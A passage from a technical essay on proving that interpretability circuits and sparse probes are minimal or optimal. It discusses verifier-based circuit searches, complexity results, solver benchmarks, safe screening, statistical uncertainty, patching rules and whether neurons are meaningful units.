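Hadad and colleagues tested the method on the MNIST network, with a separate circuit for each of 50 images. They required both kinds of robustness at once, with ε = 0.01 for the input, ε = 0.012 for the patching values and δ = 2. This takes three stacked networks: the full model on the input, the circuit on the same input, and another full model to supply the patching values.

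The search covered blocking sets of at most three components. With 34 neurons, there are 34 single components, 561 pairs and 5,984 triples, or 6,579 sets in total. Each query had a 30-second limit, and 14 ran at a time. If every set needed a query and every query used its full time, one image would take almost four hours.

The outcomes fall into three groups:

- In some runs, the hitting set itself passed the faithfulness test. If the test is monotonic, this proves that it is the smallest circuit.
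- In some runs, the greedy circuit had exactly as many components as the hitting set. The greedy circuit is then also proved smallest, again assuming monotonicity.
- In the remaining runs, the hitting set gives only a lower bound. If it has nine components and the greedy circuit has eleven, for example, the smallest circuit has nine, ten or eleven.

Hadad and colleagues plot the sizes but don't state how many runs are in each group. They also don't report a timeout rate for this experiment, although they do for the others. Without these numbers, it is hard to tell how often the method settles the question.

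In the experiments, no circuit was smaller than its hitting set. A smaller one would have shown that the test was not monotonic or that the list contained a false blocking set. This is only weak evidence against either problem, because the greedy and binary searches that produced the circuits weren't designed to find such exceptions. The binary search finished fastest but left larger circuits, the greedy pass took longer and found smaller ones, and the hitting-set method was slowest.

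Hadad and colleagues excluded one further run, in which the procedure returned an empty circuit. All the components could take their values from slightly different images without moving the output beyond the tolerance, so patching from such a small region may be a weak test of faithfulness. An empty circuit is the smallest possible, but it explains nothing about how the network recognises the digit.

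The limit of three components could matter more in models with a lot of redundancy. If any one of four components can do a job, the model fails only when all four are missing. A search that stops at three would never find this blocking set, so the lower bound would not account for that job. This could happen with GPT-2's circuit for indirect object identification, which has backup heads.

### Proofs about language models

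Researchers have proved some related properties of language models, but not that a circuit in an ordinary one is the smallest. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied two attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small, both of which earlier work had identified as detectors of repeated names. They tested whether each head's most-attended token stays the same when every token's vector changes slightly. At the smallest change they tested, they could certify this on all 60 prompts for one head but on only one prompt for the other, despite the heads' shared label. A missing certificate doesn't prove that a head is unstable. Even a certified head could fall outside a faithful circuit, because the certificate covers only where the head attends.

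*Certified Circuits* (2026) instead offers a guarantee about how stable the selection of components is when the dataset changes. It runs a circuit-finding method on many randomly altered versions of a dataset and derives a limit on how much the dataset can change before the decision to include a component changes. The guarantee holds at a chosen confidence level and does not cover the circuit's faithfulness or size.

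*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) comes closest to a proof of minimality at the scale of GPT-2. The task was to choose a single or double closing quotation mark to match the opening one. Circuits extracted from the model repeatedly fell just short of perfect accuracy. One with 17 edges gave the right answer on 511 of 512 new prompts. On a similar task with brackets, a circuit was right on all 512 only when it had grown to 340 edges and included all 144 attention heads.

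Somani had already simplified this model by training it with simpler activation functions and then removing its normalisation layers. To make a proof possible, he also replaced the attention patterns of two heads with short symbolic programs, and later found that the circuit needed only one of these heads. The final circuit has three edges and runs from the token embeddings through the first MLP and that head to the output. In about 67 seconds, a program using exact fractions proved that the circuit gives the right answer on every prompt in a fixed list of 1,280. The proof applies to the altered model on those prompts. The model also has another route to the answer, since it still got 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts right with both modified heads switched off.

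Somani also proved that removing any one of the three edges causes errors on 640 prompts, which makes the circuit locally minimal. He explicitly doesn't claim that it is the smallest. For example, a two-edge circuit might skip the first MLP, and removing edges from this one would never reveal it. Whether a smaller circuit exists should be easy to settle, because only a few hundred circuits with one or two edges could carry information from the input to the output, and a single wrong answer rules one out.

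## How does the cost grow with the size of the problem?

A researcher can check a few hundred circuits one by one. Larger models have far too many alternatives for this, and each check can also require a lot of computation. Complexity theory describes the worst case for both problems, and experiments with recent solvers show how hard they tend to be in practice.

### What complexity theory rules out

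In this theory, an algorithm counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. A fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem would also give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems for which decades of work have found none, so most theorists believe that no such algorithm exists. There are still two possible ways around this difficulty.

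A researcher might settle for a nearly optimal answer. Some NP-hard problems have fast algorithms that guarantee a result within 10% of the best, or within 1% with more computing time. Others are hard to approximate, which means that a fast algorithm with such a guarantee would lead to fast exact algorithms for every problem in NP.

The difficulty might also come from a quantity that stays small in practice, such as the number k of neurons in the answer. Testing every group of five neurons in a layer of 2,048 takes about 3 × 10¹⁴ tests, because the number of groups grows roughly as nᵏ, where n is the number of neurons in the layer. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps that grows steeply only with k, such as 2ᵏ × n. The same search would then take 65,536 steps, and doubling the width of the layer would only double that number.

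Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied whether either workaround exists for circuits. They used ReLU multilayer perceptrons and treated each neuron as a component. The table gives their results for known inputs. Each "no" assumes standard conjectures, such as P ≠ NP.

| Question | Fast in general? | Fast for small answers in shallow networks? | Fast and nearly optimal? |
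|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest circuit that gives the model's output on its own? | no | no | no |
| What is the smallest set whose removal changes the output? | no | no | no |
| What is the smallest set that changes the output when fixed at a given value? | no | no | no |
| What is the smallest set to patch so that the model gives another input's output? | no | no | no |
| What is the smallest set that overlaps every circuit sufficient for the output? | no | no | no |
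| Does the output survive the loss of any k neurons from a given group? | no | no, unless the group is small | open |
| Which circuit is quasi-minimal? | yes | yes | – |
| Which neurons fire on one set of inputs and not on another? | yes | yes | – |

Finding a small sufficient circuit stays hard even if the circuit, the weights, and the numbers of layers, inputs and outputs are all small. It becomes feasible if the network is both shallow and narrow, but such a network has so few neurons that a computer can try every subset anyway.

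For sufficient circuits, the approximation results rule out a fast algorithm that comes arbitrarily close to the smallest size, but they don't rule out one that always returns at most twice as many neurons as necessary. For the smallest set that overlaps every sufficient circuit, Adolfi and colleagues rule out any fast algorithm that is guaranteed to stay within a constant factor of the smallest size.

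The feasible questions have weaker requirements. A researcher can find neurons that fire on one set of inputs and not on another by checking each neuron separately, without searching through combinations. For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about 15 tests, while repeated greedy passes could need 528 million tests to reach a locally minimal one. It is still an open problem whether a fast algorithm can always find a subset-minimal circuit when the circuit's size is not limited.

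The question about losing neurons from a given group is useful when a researcher already suspects which components back each other up. The eleven primary and backup heads in GPT-2's circuit for indirect object identification have only 2,048 subsets, so a researcher could switch off each one in turn.

Finding a small circuit that matches the model on every possible input is harder still. For one known input, a single run is enough to check a proposed circuit, and a program can translate the search into a satisfiability problem, for which good solvers exist. Satisfiability means deciding whether some assignment of true and false meets a list of logical conditions. For all inputs, even checking a proposed circuit can require a search through the inputs, and Adolfi and colleagues prove that this version of the search belongs to a complexity class that theorists believe is harder. They think this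 difference partly explains why some circuits look faithful on a dataset but fail elsewhere.

### A network that encodes a hard problem

The proof for small sufficient circuits starts from the clique problem, which is NP-hard. Given a list of who knows whom, it asks whether some k people all know one another. Adolfi and colleagues turn the list into a network with four layers:

- an input neuron, set to 1
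- a neuron for each person, which fires when the input is 1
- a neuron for each pair of people who know each other, which fires only if the neurons of both people fire
- an output neuron, which fires only if at least k(k − 1)/2 of the pair neurons fire

Suppose the full network fires and k = 3, so the output needs three active pair neurons. A circuit of at most eight neurons that also fires must include the input neuron, the output neuron and at least three pair neurons, which leaves room for at most three neurons that represent people. Three people form three acquainted pairs only if they all know one another. Such a circuit therefore exists exactly when the list contains three mutual acquaintances, so a fast method for finding small circuits would also be a fast method for finding cliques.

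This construction also shows why the problem stays hard for shallow networks and small circuits. The network has four layers and every connection has weight 1, no matter how many people are on the list, and the size of the circuit depends only on k. An algorithm that was fast for small circuits in shallow networks would also be fast at finding small cliques in huge lists, and theorists believe no such algorithm exists.

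### What makes an instance hard in practice

Nobody trained that network, and a trained one could be much easier to search. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but say the evidence so far is against it, since existing methods for finding circuits often give unfaithful or conflicting results. I don't think this evidence shows much about exact methods, because those existing methods are heuristics, and a heuristic can fail on an easy problem. In the example with three neurons, greedy search picks the wrong pair even though there are only three pairs to compare.

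There is direct evidence that size alone is a poor predictor of difficulty for sparse linear models. Liu and Lodi simulated classification problems with k = 10, a correlation parameter of 0.9, and as many examples as variables. With 500 variables, their solver needed 4,348 seconds and 3.8 million branches. With 16,000 variables, there are about 10¹⁵ times as many subsets, but the solver finished in 101 seconds after 3,865 branches.

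The larger problem was probably easier because it also had more examples, which sped up the solver in the earlier regression simulations too. Bertsimas and colleagues prove a related result for classification with independent Gaussian variables and equal true coefficients. The best-fitting subset is very probably the true one once the number of examples exceeds a threshold, which is at most

C(2 + σ²) k log(p − k),

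where p is the number of variables, σ² is the variance of the noise and C is a constant. Doubling k roughly doubles this limit, and more noise raises it too. Going from 2,048 variables to 53,248 with k = 5 raises it by only 43%.

Correlation between the variables has a large effect on the size of the search. In regression tests with 1,000 variables, the commercial solver Gurobi needed 653 branches at a correlation of 0.5 (Liu and colleagues) and 7,842 at 0.9 (Liu and Lodi). The two tests also set different limits on the coefficients, but that difference should have made the search harder at 0.5, where the limit was looser.

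Solving time also depends on the kind of target. On the simulated problems with 500 variables, Liu and Lodi's solver took 22 seconds for regression and almost 200 times as long for classification. Most probes are classifiers, so the classification time is the relevant one for interpretability.

The tree grows with k, but far more slowly than the number of subsets does. On the customer-transaction data, increasing k from 6 to 10 multiplied the number of subsets by about 100 billion and the number of branches by 23. A weaker ridge term also slows the search.

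### Costs across the studies

The studies used different computers and ridge weights, so the table shows only rough differences in scale. DOROTHEA is a dataset from drug discovery.

| Study and data | Candidates | Size of answer | Method | Time limit | Time | Proved optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues, neurons | 50 | 1–8 | cutting planes | 60 s | 53 s on average | often not for larger k |
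| Bertsimas and colleagues, simulated | 50,000 | 5 | cutting planes | – | under 60 s | yes |
| Bertsimas and colleagues, simulated | 5,000 | 20 | cutting planes | 30 min | 30 min | no, gap of 40–46% |
| Liu and colleagues, simulated regression | 16,000 | 10 | branch-and-bound | 2 h | 151 s | yes |
| Liu and Lodi, simulated classification | 500 | 10 | branch-and-bound on a GPU | 3 h | 4,348 s | yes |
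| Liu and Lodi, simulated classification | 16,000 | 10 | branch-and-bound on a GPU | 3 h | 101 s | yes |
| Liu and Lodi, DOROTHEA | 89,989 | 45 | branch-and-bound on a GPU | 3 h | 2,198 s | yes |
| La Rosa and Gilpin, labels for a neuron | 1,198 | 3 | best-first search | – | 5,768 s | yes |
| Hadad and colleagues, MNIST circuit | 34 | 15.8 | greedy removal with a verifier | 45 s per test | 612 s | no, only faithful |
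| Hadad and colleagues, CIFAR-10 circuit | 72 | 19.2 | greedy removal with a verifier | 45 s per test | 2,971 s | no, only faithful |
| Hadad and colleagues, smallest MNIST circuit | 34 | – | hitting sets with a verifier | 30 s per test | – | in some runs |

The searches in the first two rows used the same method, but it often ran out of time on the neurons, even though their pool was a thousand times smaller. The larger values of k for the neurons may explain part of the difference. In the simulated data, a few variables determine the label, whereas many of the 50 neurons may carry overlapping information about a property, which makes it hard to prove that one subset is the best.

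This is a reason for caution about the newer solvers as well. Liu and Lodi did not test their solver on neurons or learned features. Running it on the pools of 50 that the older method could not solve would be an easy test of how much of its speed carries over.

### Removing variables with proof

Safe screening shrinks the pool of variables before the main search. Unlike filtering by a heuristic score, it removes a variable only after proving that no optimal subset contains it.

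The proof needs the loss of the best subset found so far and a lower bound from the relaxation. Solving the relaxation gives every neuron a value (γ/2)rⱼ², as in the cutting-plane method, and the lower bound subtracts the k largest of these values. Forcing a neuron outside these k into the subset replaces one that has a larger value, so the bound rises by the difference between their values.

Suppose k = 3, the relaxation gives a bound of 0.27, and the best triple found so far has a loss of 0.30. The largest values are 0.09, 0.06, 0.05 and 0.05, so two neurons tie for third.

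- A neuron with a value of 0.01 would have to replace one with 0.05. The bound for triples that contain it is 0.27 + 0.04 = 0.31. No such triple can beat 0.30, so the solver removes the neuron.
- A neuron with a value of 0.03 raises the bound only to 0.29, so it stays in the pool.
- Leaving out the neuron with a value of 0.09 would bring in one with 0.05 and raise the bound to 0.31. Every optimal triple therefore contains this neuron.

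This rule never wrongly removes a suppressor, no matter how small the suppressor's average difference between the classes is. The certificate for the reduced pool also holds for the whole layer.

Safe screening tends to fail when the search is already hard. In *Fast Presolving Framework For Sparsity Constrained Convex Quadratic Programming*, Tan and Wang (2026) applied the standard rule to simulated data with 5,000 variables, 200 examples and k = 10. Before the search began, the rule fixed 48.7% of the selection variables at the strongest of five ridge weights and none at the three weakest. In one simulated physical system, the share fell from 97.9% to zero when the ridge weight was lowered by one step, and in another it was zero at every weight tested. A weaker ridge term widens the gap between the relaxation and the best subset, and the rule can remove a neuron only if the neuron's value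 is low enough to make up for that gap.

Tan and Wang improve on this by testing several variables together. In the example, two neurons with values of 0.03 each survive when tested individually. Forcing both into the triple would displace neurons with values of 0.06 and 0.05, so the bound would rise to 0.27 + 0.11 − 0.06 = 0.32. The solver can therefore add the constraint that at most one of the two is selected. The number of possible such constraints grows exponentially, so Tan and Wang devised a way to keep only the most useful ones. Their method cut the total running time by a factor of 1.7 to 3.0 compared with earlier screening methods. They tested it on regression but say the proof extends to other convex losses, which would include those used for probes.

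Tighter relaxations would also make screening more effective, but Tan and Wang point out that finding one often requires solving an additional semidefinite program, which can take too long for a step meant to save time.

### Faster search

A warm start gives the solver a good solution to start with, so it can discard branches earlier. It helps less when the solver already finds the best subset quickly and spends the rest of its time raising the lower bound, as Bertsimas and colleagues observed.

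Reusing cuts addresses the lower bound directly. A cut holds for subsets of every size, because the size limit k appears only in the program that proposes the next subset. In a series of searches like Baker's, from eight features down to one, the solver could keep all the cuts from earlier searches as long as the data and the ridge weight stay the same.

Graphics processors (GPUs) have brought the largest recent gains in speed. They work best when they apply the same arithmetic to a lot of data at once, but ordinary branch-and-bound examines one branch at a time and fixes different variables in each. Liu and Lodi put the coefficients of many branches in one matrix, so that a single matrix multiplication advances all of them. They fill the places of fixed variables with dummy values so the GPU can sort every column the same way. The CPU keeps track of the tree.

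They also prove that the relaxed coefficients determine how fully each variable is selected. The GPU can therefore form a candidate subset from the variables with the largest coefficients, and select the next variable to branch on, without solving another optimization problem.

On the simulated problem with 500 variables, this solver processed about 870 branches a second. The group's earlier solver, which also used a GPU but handled one branch at a time, processed about four a second and still had a gap of 70% after three hours. Increasing the batch size stopped helping at around 1,000 branches for regression and 33,000 for classification.

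Even a 200-fold speedup is only a constant factor. On the customer-transaction data, each additional variable in the answer roughly doubled the number of branches. If that pattern continued, processing branches 200 times faster would allow seven or eight more variables in the same time.

### Too many subsets, or too costly a test?

For probes, testing one subset takes little compute, and the main obstacle is the number of subsets. Good bounds have already greatly reduced how many need testing. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, has 53,248 MLP neurons in each layer, fewer than the 89,989 variables in DOROTHEA. If activations are no harder to search than that dataset, an exact search over a whole layer is feasible. At 100 seconds per search, one GPU would need about two weeks to search for 100 properties in each of the model's 126 layers.

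Searching all the layers together would be a much larger problem. The model has about 6.7 million MLP neurons, 75 times as many variables as DOROTHEA, and storing their activations on 10,000 examples would take about 268 gigabytes at four bytes per activation.

Circuits are harder because no one has a comparable bound on measured faithfulness. A researcher could list blocking sets by testing each candidate set with ordinary patching. The 144 heads and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small form 632,866 sets of up to three components, which would take about 18 hours to test at a tenth of a second each. The resulting list would give a valid lower bound only if the test was monotonic. The model's 32,491 edges form about 5.7 trillion triples, which would take some 18,000 years to test at the same speed. Nikankin and colleagues add up precomputed scores instead of testing each set.

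When each test is a proof, testing becomes the bottleneck. For the MNIST network, Hadad and colleagues needed about 18 seconds per component with the verifier, compared with 9 milliseconds with sampled images. The TaxiNet network has only eight filters, but each proof still took over 22 seconds, partly because it ran without a GPU. For the CIFAR-10 network, each proof took about 41 seconds.

The verifier has to account for every unit in the network, whichever parts the researcher has chosen as components. Treating a whole attention head as one component therefore reduces the number of subsets but doesn't make verification easier. The MNIST network has 10,479 trainable parameters, and GPT-2 small has about 12,000 times as many. Attention also makes verification harder because it multiplies activations together. A verifier can encode a ReLU unit exactly, but it can only bound these products,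 and the bounds may be loose.

Existing proofs about language models avoid most of this computation because their claims are narrower. Somani's proof, for example, covers a fixed list of prompts, so the computation grows only in proportion to the length of the list. But a list can cover only a tiny fraction of possible prompts. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens.

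Hadad and colleagues expect their method to scale to larger models as verifiers improve. Verifiers have improved quickly, but verifying a ReLU network is NP-hard, and each circuit search requires at least one verification for every component it tries to remove.

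## What may a researcher claim once a subset is proved optimal?

When a search finishes, its certificate covers only the problem the researcher gave the solver. For a probe, that problem consists of one objective (including the ridge weight), one set of labelled examples, one candidate pool and one size limit. For a circuit, it also includes one patching rule. A researcher who reports that "neurons 7, 212 and 1,530 encode French" is claiming much more than the certificate covers. The solver may have proved only that, among the 50 neurons with the largest mean difference in one layer, no other three give a lower hinge loss plus ridge penalty on 10,000 particular passages.

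The word "encode" can mislead too, because a model may not use everything a probe can read from it. For example, Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to find one digit of a number in another base. Given a number N, a base B and a digit position D, the model must return ⌊N/Bᴰ⌋ mod B, so for 255 in base 16 and position 1 the answer is 15. A linear probe could read N/Bᴰ almost perfectly (R² = 0.96) from the activations at the token for D, which suggests the model computes N/Bᴰ there and passes it on.

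Darade and Thorat then replaced what the answer positions read from that token with values from another prompt. The answer never changed when the other prompt had a different N or B, but when it had a different D, the model gave the other prompt's answer 99.8% of the time. The answer positions were therefore using only D from that token, although its activations contained much more information.

### What the proof adds

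A certificate is most useful for negative claims, but their wording needs care. If a solver proves that no three neurons in the pool reach a loss below 0.25, three neurons might still classify every example correctly. With hinge loss, a probe that gives each example a score of 0.75 on the correct side has a loss of 0.25 and 100% accuracy, and a strong ridge penalty favours small scores like these.

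To prove that no three neurons reach a given accuracy, the solver has to count mistakes directly. This takes another 0/1 variable eᵢ for each example, which is 1 if the probe may get that example wrong:

minimise Σᵢ eᵢ

subject to yᵢ(b + Σⱼ wⱼxᵢⱼ) ≥ 1 − Meᵢ for every example i,

together with the usual limit on the number of neurons. With 5,000 examples, that means 5,000 extra variables, and the large constant M loosens the relaxation here just as it does for the coefficients. Most researchers will find it easier to state the negative claim in terms of the loss.

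The claim that no three neurons bring the loss below 0.25 also gives a lower bound on size, because it implies that at least four are needed. When the pool of neurons is tiny, a researcher can get such bounds without a solver. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) started from a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. Removing 18 neurons from the open model Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". This shows that the group matters, but not how many of the 18 neurons are necessary.

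Yavuz wrote 20 two-step questions of this kind and kept the ones that each of three smaller models could answer. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone, such as who the main character of *The Lion King* is. Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that made the model prefer "Simba" had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B.

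These are exact minimums, but only for the 12 selected neurons. Yavuz chose the six with the largest measured effects and the next six by a gradient estimate, and a group of three elsewhere in the model might have had the same effect. In four cases, overwriting all 12 neurons did not change the preferred answer, and the complete search showed that no smaller subset changed it either. The failure of all 12 doesn't by itself rule out a smaller subset, since neurons can cancel one another.

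The proof also lets a researcher measure a heuristic's error. If greedy search finds a triple with a loss of 0.31 and the proven minimum is 0.30, greedy search has added 0.01 to the loss, and any other fault in the result must come from the objective, the data or the pool. Results from the integer program for circuits, for example, suggested that poor search was not the main problem.

### Could the winner just be lucky?

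In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Parts of its brain seemed to respond, because a standard analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux and colleagues, who named their paper after this study, argue that interpretability researchers should treat their findings as statistical estimates and report the uncertainty. Exact search looks especially vulnerable to such false positives, since it compares every subset in the pool.

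The size of the problem is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a researcher fits one classifier to each of the 19,600 triples in a pool of 50 neurons, then picks the classifier with the highest accuracy on 5,000 held-out examples. The classifiers are fixed before the researcher looks at these examples, so if the examples are independent, the limit on sampling error given earlier for neuron descriptions applies here too. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality. With n examples, the chance that one classifier's measured accuracy is off by more than t is at most 2e^(−2nt²). With C classifiers, the chance is at most C times as large, and setting it to 0.05 gives

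t = √(ln(2C/0.05) / 2n) = √(ln 784,000 / 10,000) = √(13.57 / 10,000) ≈ 0.037.

With 95% confidence, then, all 19,600 measured accuracies are within 3.7 percentage points of the true ones. If the winner scores 90%, its true accuracy is at least 86.3%, and none of the others has a true accuracy above 93.7%. A negative claim about these classifiers therefore survives if it leaves a margin of 3.7 points. (Other coefficients on the same triples could do better, since the calculation covers only one classifier for each.)

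The evidence that this particular triple is the best is much weaker. A triple that scores 89% on the held-out examples could have a higher true accuracy than the winner. To guarantee that a one-point lead is real, the researcher would need to estimate every triple's accuracy to within half a point, which takes about 271,000 examples.

Searching more subsets costs surprisingly little, because C appears inside a logarithm:

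| Classifiers compared on 5,000 examples | Margin at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 points |
| 19,600 (all triples from 50 neurons) | 3.7 points |
| 1,429,559,296 (all triples from 2,048 neurons) | 5.0 points |

The first row applies to most uses of an exact solver. The solver picks its subset on the training data, and the researcher tests only that subset on new examples, so the margin is 1.9 points however many subsets the solver considered. However, the certificate covers only the training data. The researcher knows how well the chosen triple does on new examples, but not whether another triple would do better there.

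Hoeffding's bound is also looser than necessary when two triples are tested on the same examples. If the winner and a rival disagree on only 200 of the 5,000 examples, the standard error of the difference in their accuracies is about √200/5,000, or 0.28 percentage points. A lead of about 1.8 points over that rival would be convincing even after correcting for all 192 million pairs of classifiers.

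### When many subsets are nearly as good

More data can settle which of two triples is better, even when the difference is too small to matter. A branch-and-bound solver can list the near-optimal subsets, which statisticians call a Rashomon set. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes methods that list the whole set from methods that compute only its extreme properties.

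For neurons, one useful extreme is the lowest loss that a subset can reach without a given neuron. In the earlier branch-and-bound example, the solver's lower bound on this loss was high enough to prove that neuron 7 belongs to every triple within 5% of the best, without listing those triples. A claim about neuron 7 alone would be much safer than a claim about the winning triple.

Liu and Lodi also suggest choosing from the full list of near-optimal subsets by a second criterion that the solver didn't optimise, such as calibration. An interpretability researcher could switch off each subset in turn to see which one the model depends on. This would partly make up for probes measuring only correlation.

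In complete searches within a group of 12 neurons, Yavuz often found two subsets, with no neuron in common, that could each change the model's preferred answer. Among questions where the full group changed the answer, such pairs existed in 3 of 10 for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma. They were more common when the model was less confident in its original answer (13 of 15 questions, against 4 of 13 when it was more confident). Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs a fresh test.

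Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, ask whether the usual criteria in interpretability can single out one explanation. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data would determine its parameters uniquely, and they apply the same idea to explanations. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, listed every possible circuit, and ran each as a network of its own. Of these circuits, 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then found that each circuit's neurons could be consistently read as logic gates in an average of 536 ways.

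Some of those 85 circuits probably consist of a smaller working circuit with extra parts attached, and a search for the smallest circuit would discard those parts. However, Méloux, Portet and colleagues report that sparsity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they ask why an entirely different explanation should be rejected for having one more node. A proof of minimality shows that no smaller circuit works, but preferring smaller circuits is a convention for choosing between explanations, and nothing required the network to compute in the most economical way.

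They also consider whether uniqueness matters at all. Someone who wants to predict or control a model can use any explanation that works, much as physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian forms of mechanics. Uniqueness matters more to someone who wants to know what the model is actually doing, and exact search helps this person only with the choice of components. If a complete enumeration finds only one subset, this proves that the subset is unique within the chosen tolerance, but it may still have hundreds of interpretations.

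The XOR networks are tiny, and training them on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, so language models could be less ambiguous. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to doubt this. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with model size that some circuits with little overlap must produce nearly the same output, and they will give the same answer if the model's top answer leads by a clear margin. The theorem proves only that such circuits exist, so a researcher would still need a search to find out whether another circuit of the smallest size also works.

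### Changing the data

Even if the best subset is unique on one dataset, it may differ on another. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, in which the model has to predict "D" after "A B C" because "A B C D" appeared earlier in the prompt. The task stayed the same, but some prompts used common tokens and others used rare ones. The circuits for rare tokens looked different from those for common tokens and were larger.

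The differences between the circuits meant very little. Edges that appeared only in the circuits for one frequency range also helped on the others, and in every model above 70 million parameters, a core of shared edges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated runs on the same kind of token also gave different circuits. Makou and colleagues used a greedy pruning method, which has to keep one of several interchangeable edges, and small changes in the data can change which one it keeps. The same near-ties would arise with an exact method, so certifying that each dataset's circuit is optimal wouldn't show that the model uses different mechanisms.

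Sometimes the mechanisms do seem to differ. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits from variants of the same task could overlap little and have low faithfulness on each other's prompts. It proposes grouping examples by similar computation before finding a circuit for each group. Without this grouping, a researcher could certify the smallest circuit for a mixture of mechanisms and mistake it for one mechanism. Testing each circuit on the other datasets is a simple way to check whether the mechanisms differ.

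The stability guarantee in *Certified Circuits* addresses this dependence on data directly. The method deletes each example with probability p, runs an ordinary circuit-finding algorithm on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps a component only if it can conclude, with 99.9% confidence, that the algorithm would select that component in more than a share τ of such runs. The decision then stays the same after any r additions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where

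r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋.

The default settings for images (p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95) give r = 1, so the guarantee covers a change to a single image. The largest r in the experiments was 59. At the same τ, an r of 59 would require deleting about 99% of the examples in each run, which is practical only with a large dataset.

The base algorithm could be an exact solver, but the stable circuit can still differ from an optimal one. Suppose neurons A and B are near-duplicates and every optimal subset contains one of them. If the solver selects A on half of the reduced datasets and B on the other half, neither passes the threshold, and the stable circuit omits both. Running the solver a thousand times at 100 seconds per run would also take about 28 hours.

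The experiments give some evidence that unstable components are worth dropping. For pictures of digital watches, these tended to be neurons that respond to hands and wrists. The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. Certified circuits in the image classifier ResNet-101 got 95% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with 78% for the full model, and 94% on a set of difficult photographs where the full model got 7%. A circuit that is so much more accurate than its model is not reproducing what the model does. Each circuit is also tested only on images of its own class, so one that labelled every image "crocodile" would get a perfect score on crocodiles.

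### Changing the patching rule

The patching rule can affect a circuit as much as the data can. For example, a model's output might equal the activation of one neuron, which is 2 on half of the inputs and 4 on the other half. Replacing the activation with zero gives a mean squared error of 10. Replacing it with its value on a random input gives 2, and replacing it with its average gives 1. Most of the error from zero patching comes from removing the activation's average, which is the same for every input and so holds no information about the input.

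Yavuz found the same pattern in a real model. In multiple-choice questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero cut the model's lead for the right answer by 27%, while setting random neurons to zero did almost nothing. This makes the selected group look important by the usual standards, but replacing the same neurons with their values from other questions had almost no effect, because their activations barely varied between questions. An exact search could have correctly certified this group as the most important one under zero patching.

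Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose a less arbitrary rule, which replaces a component with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(x; a), M(x))].

Here M(x) is the full model's output, M(x; a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures the difference. "Optimal" describes the replacement value, not the choice of components. No replacement independent of the input can have a lower expected loss than the optimal constant, because the expected loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from constants, and an average cannot be lower than the lowest value in it.

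For the median attention head or MLP in GPT-2 small, on indirect object identification, replacing the component's output with the best constant did 11% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 18% as much as using a value from a random prompt and 33% as much as using the mean. Li and Janson attribute the extra damage from the other replacements to what they call spoofing, where a bad replacement removes the right information and also passes misleading information to later parts of the model.

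This rule would make an exact circuit search harder, because the best constants depend on which components the circuit contains, so the solver would need new ones for every candidate. Li and Janson find these constants by gradient descent, which doesn't guarantee the true minimum. It is more practical to certify a circuit under one rule and then test it under the others. Yavuz's capital-city group would have failed that test.

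### Are neurons the right things to choose from?

A certificate for neurons is of limited use if neurons have no clear meaning. This objection weakened in late 2026. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative sign of a neuron's activation) have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata cautions that the figure depends on how weak the activations examined are and on what counts as one job. Shone and Dunlap found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent related concepts.

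If a neuron's positive and negative activations have different functions, an exact search should treat them as separate candidates. An ordinary probe gives each neuron one coefficient, so it cannot use the positive values and ignore the negative ones. Replacing each activation x with two features, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), gives each sign its own coefficient. In a layer of 2,048 neurons, this raises the number of triples from 1.4 billion to 11.4 billion, which recent solvers should be able to handle.

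Neurons that make sense individually may still work in very large groups. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, that neurons are sparse as well as easy to describe. In one model, keeping about 8% of the neurons they tested on each token raised loss by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of the neurons they had. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 per token in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest.

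Those figures are for predicting text in general, and a single narrow behaviour may need far fewer neurons. They also come from keeping the most active neurons, so a better selection might need fewer. But they make it plausible that the smallest faithful circuit for some behaviours is too large for anyone to read. testingthewaters (2026) adds in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that researchers wanted interpretability partly to anticipate problems in unfamiliar situations, and that results on ordinary text may not carry over to those situations.

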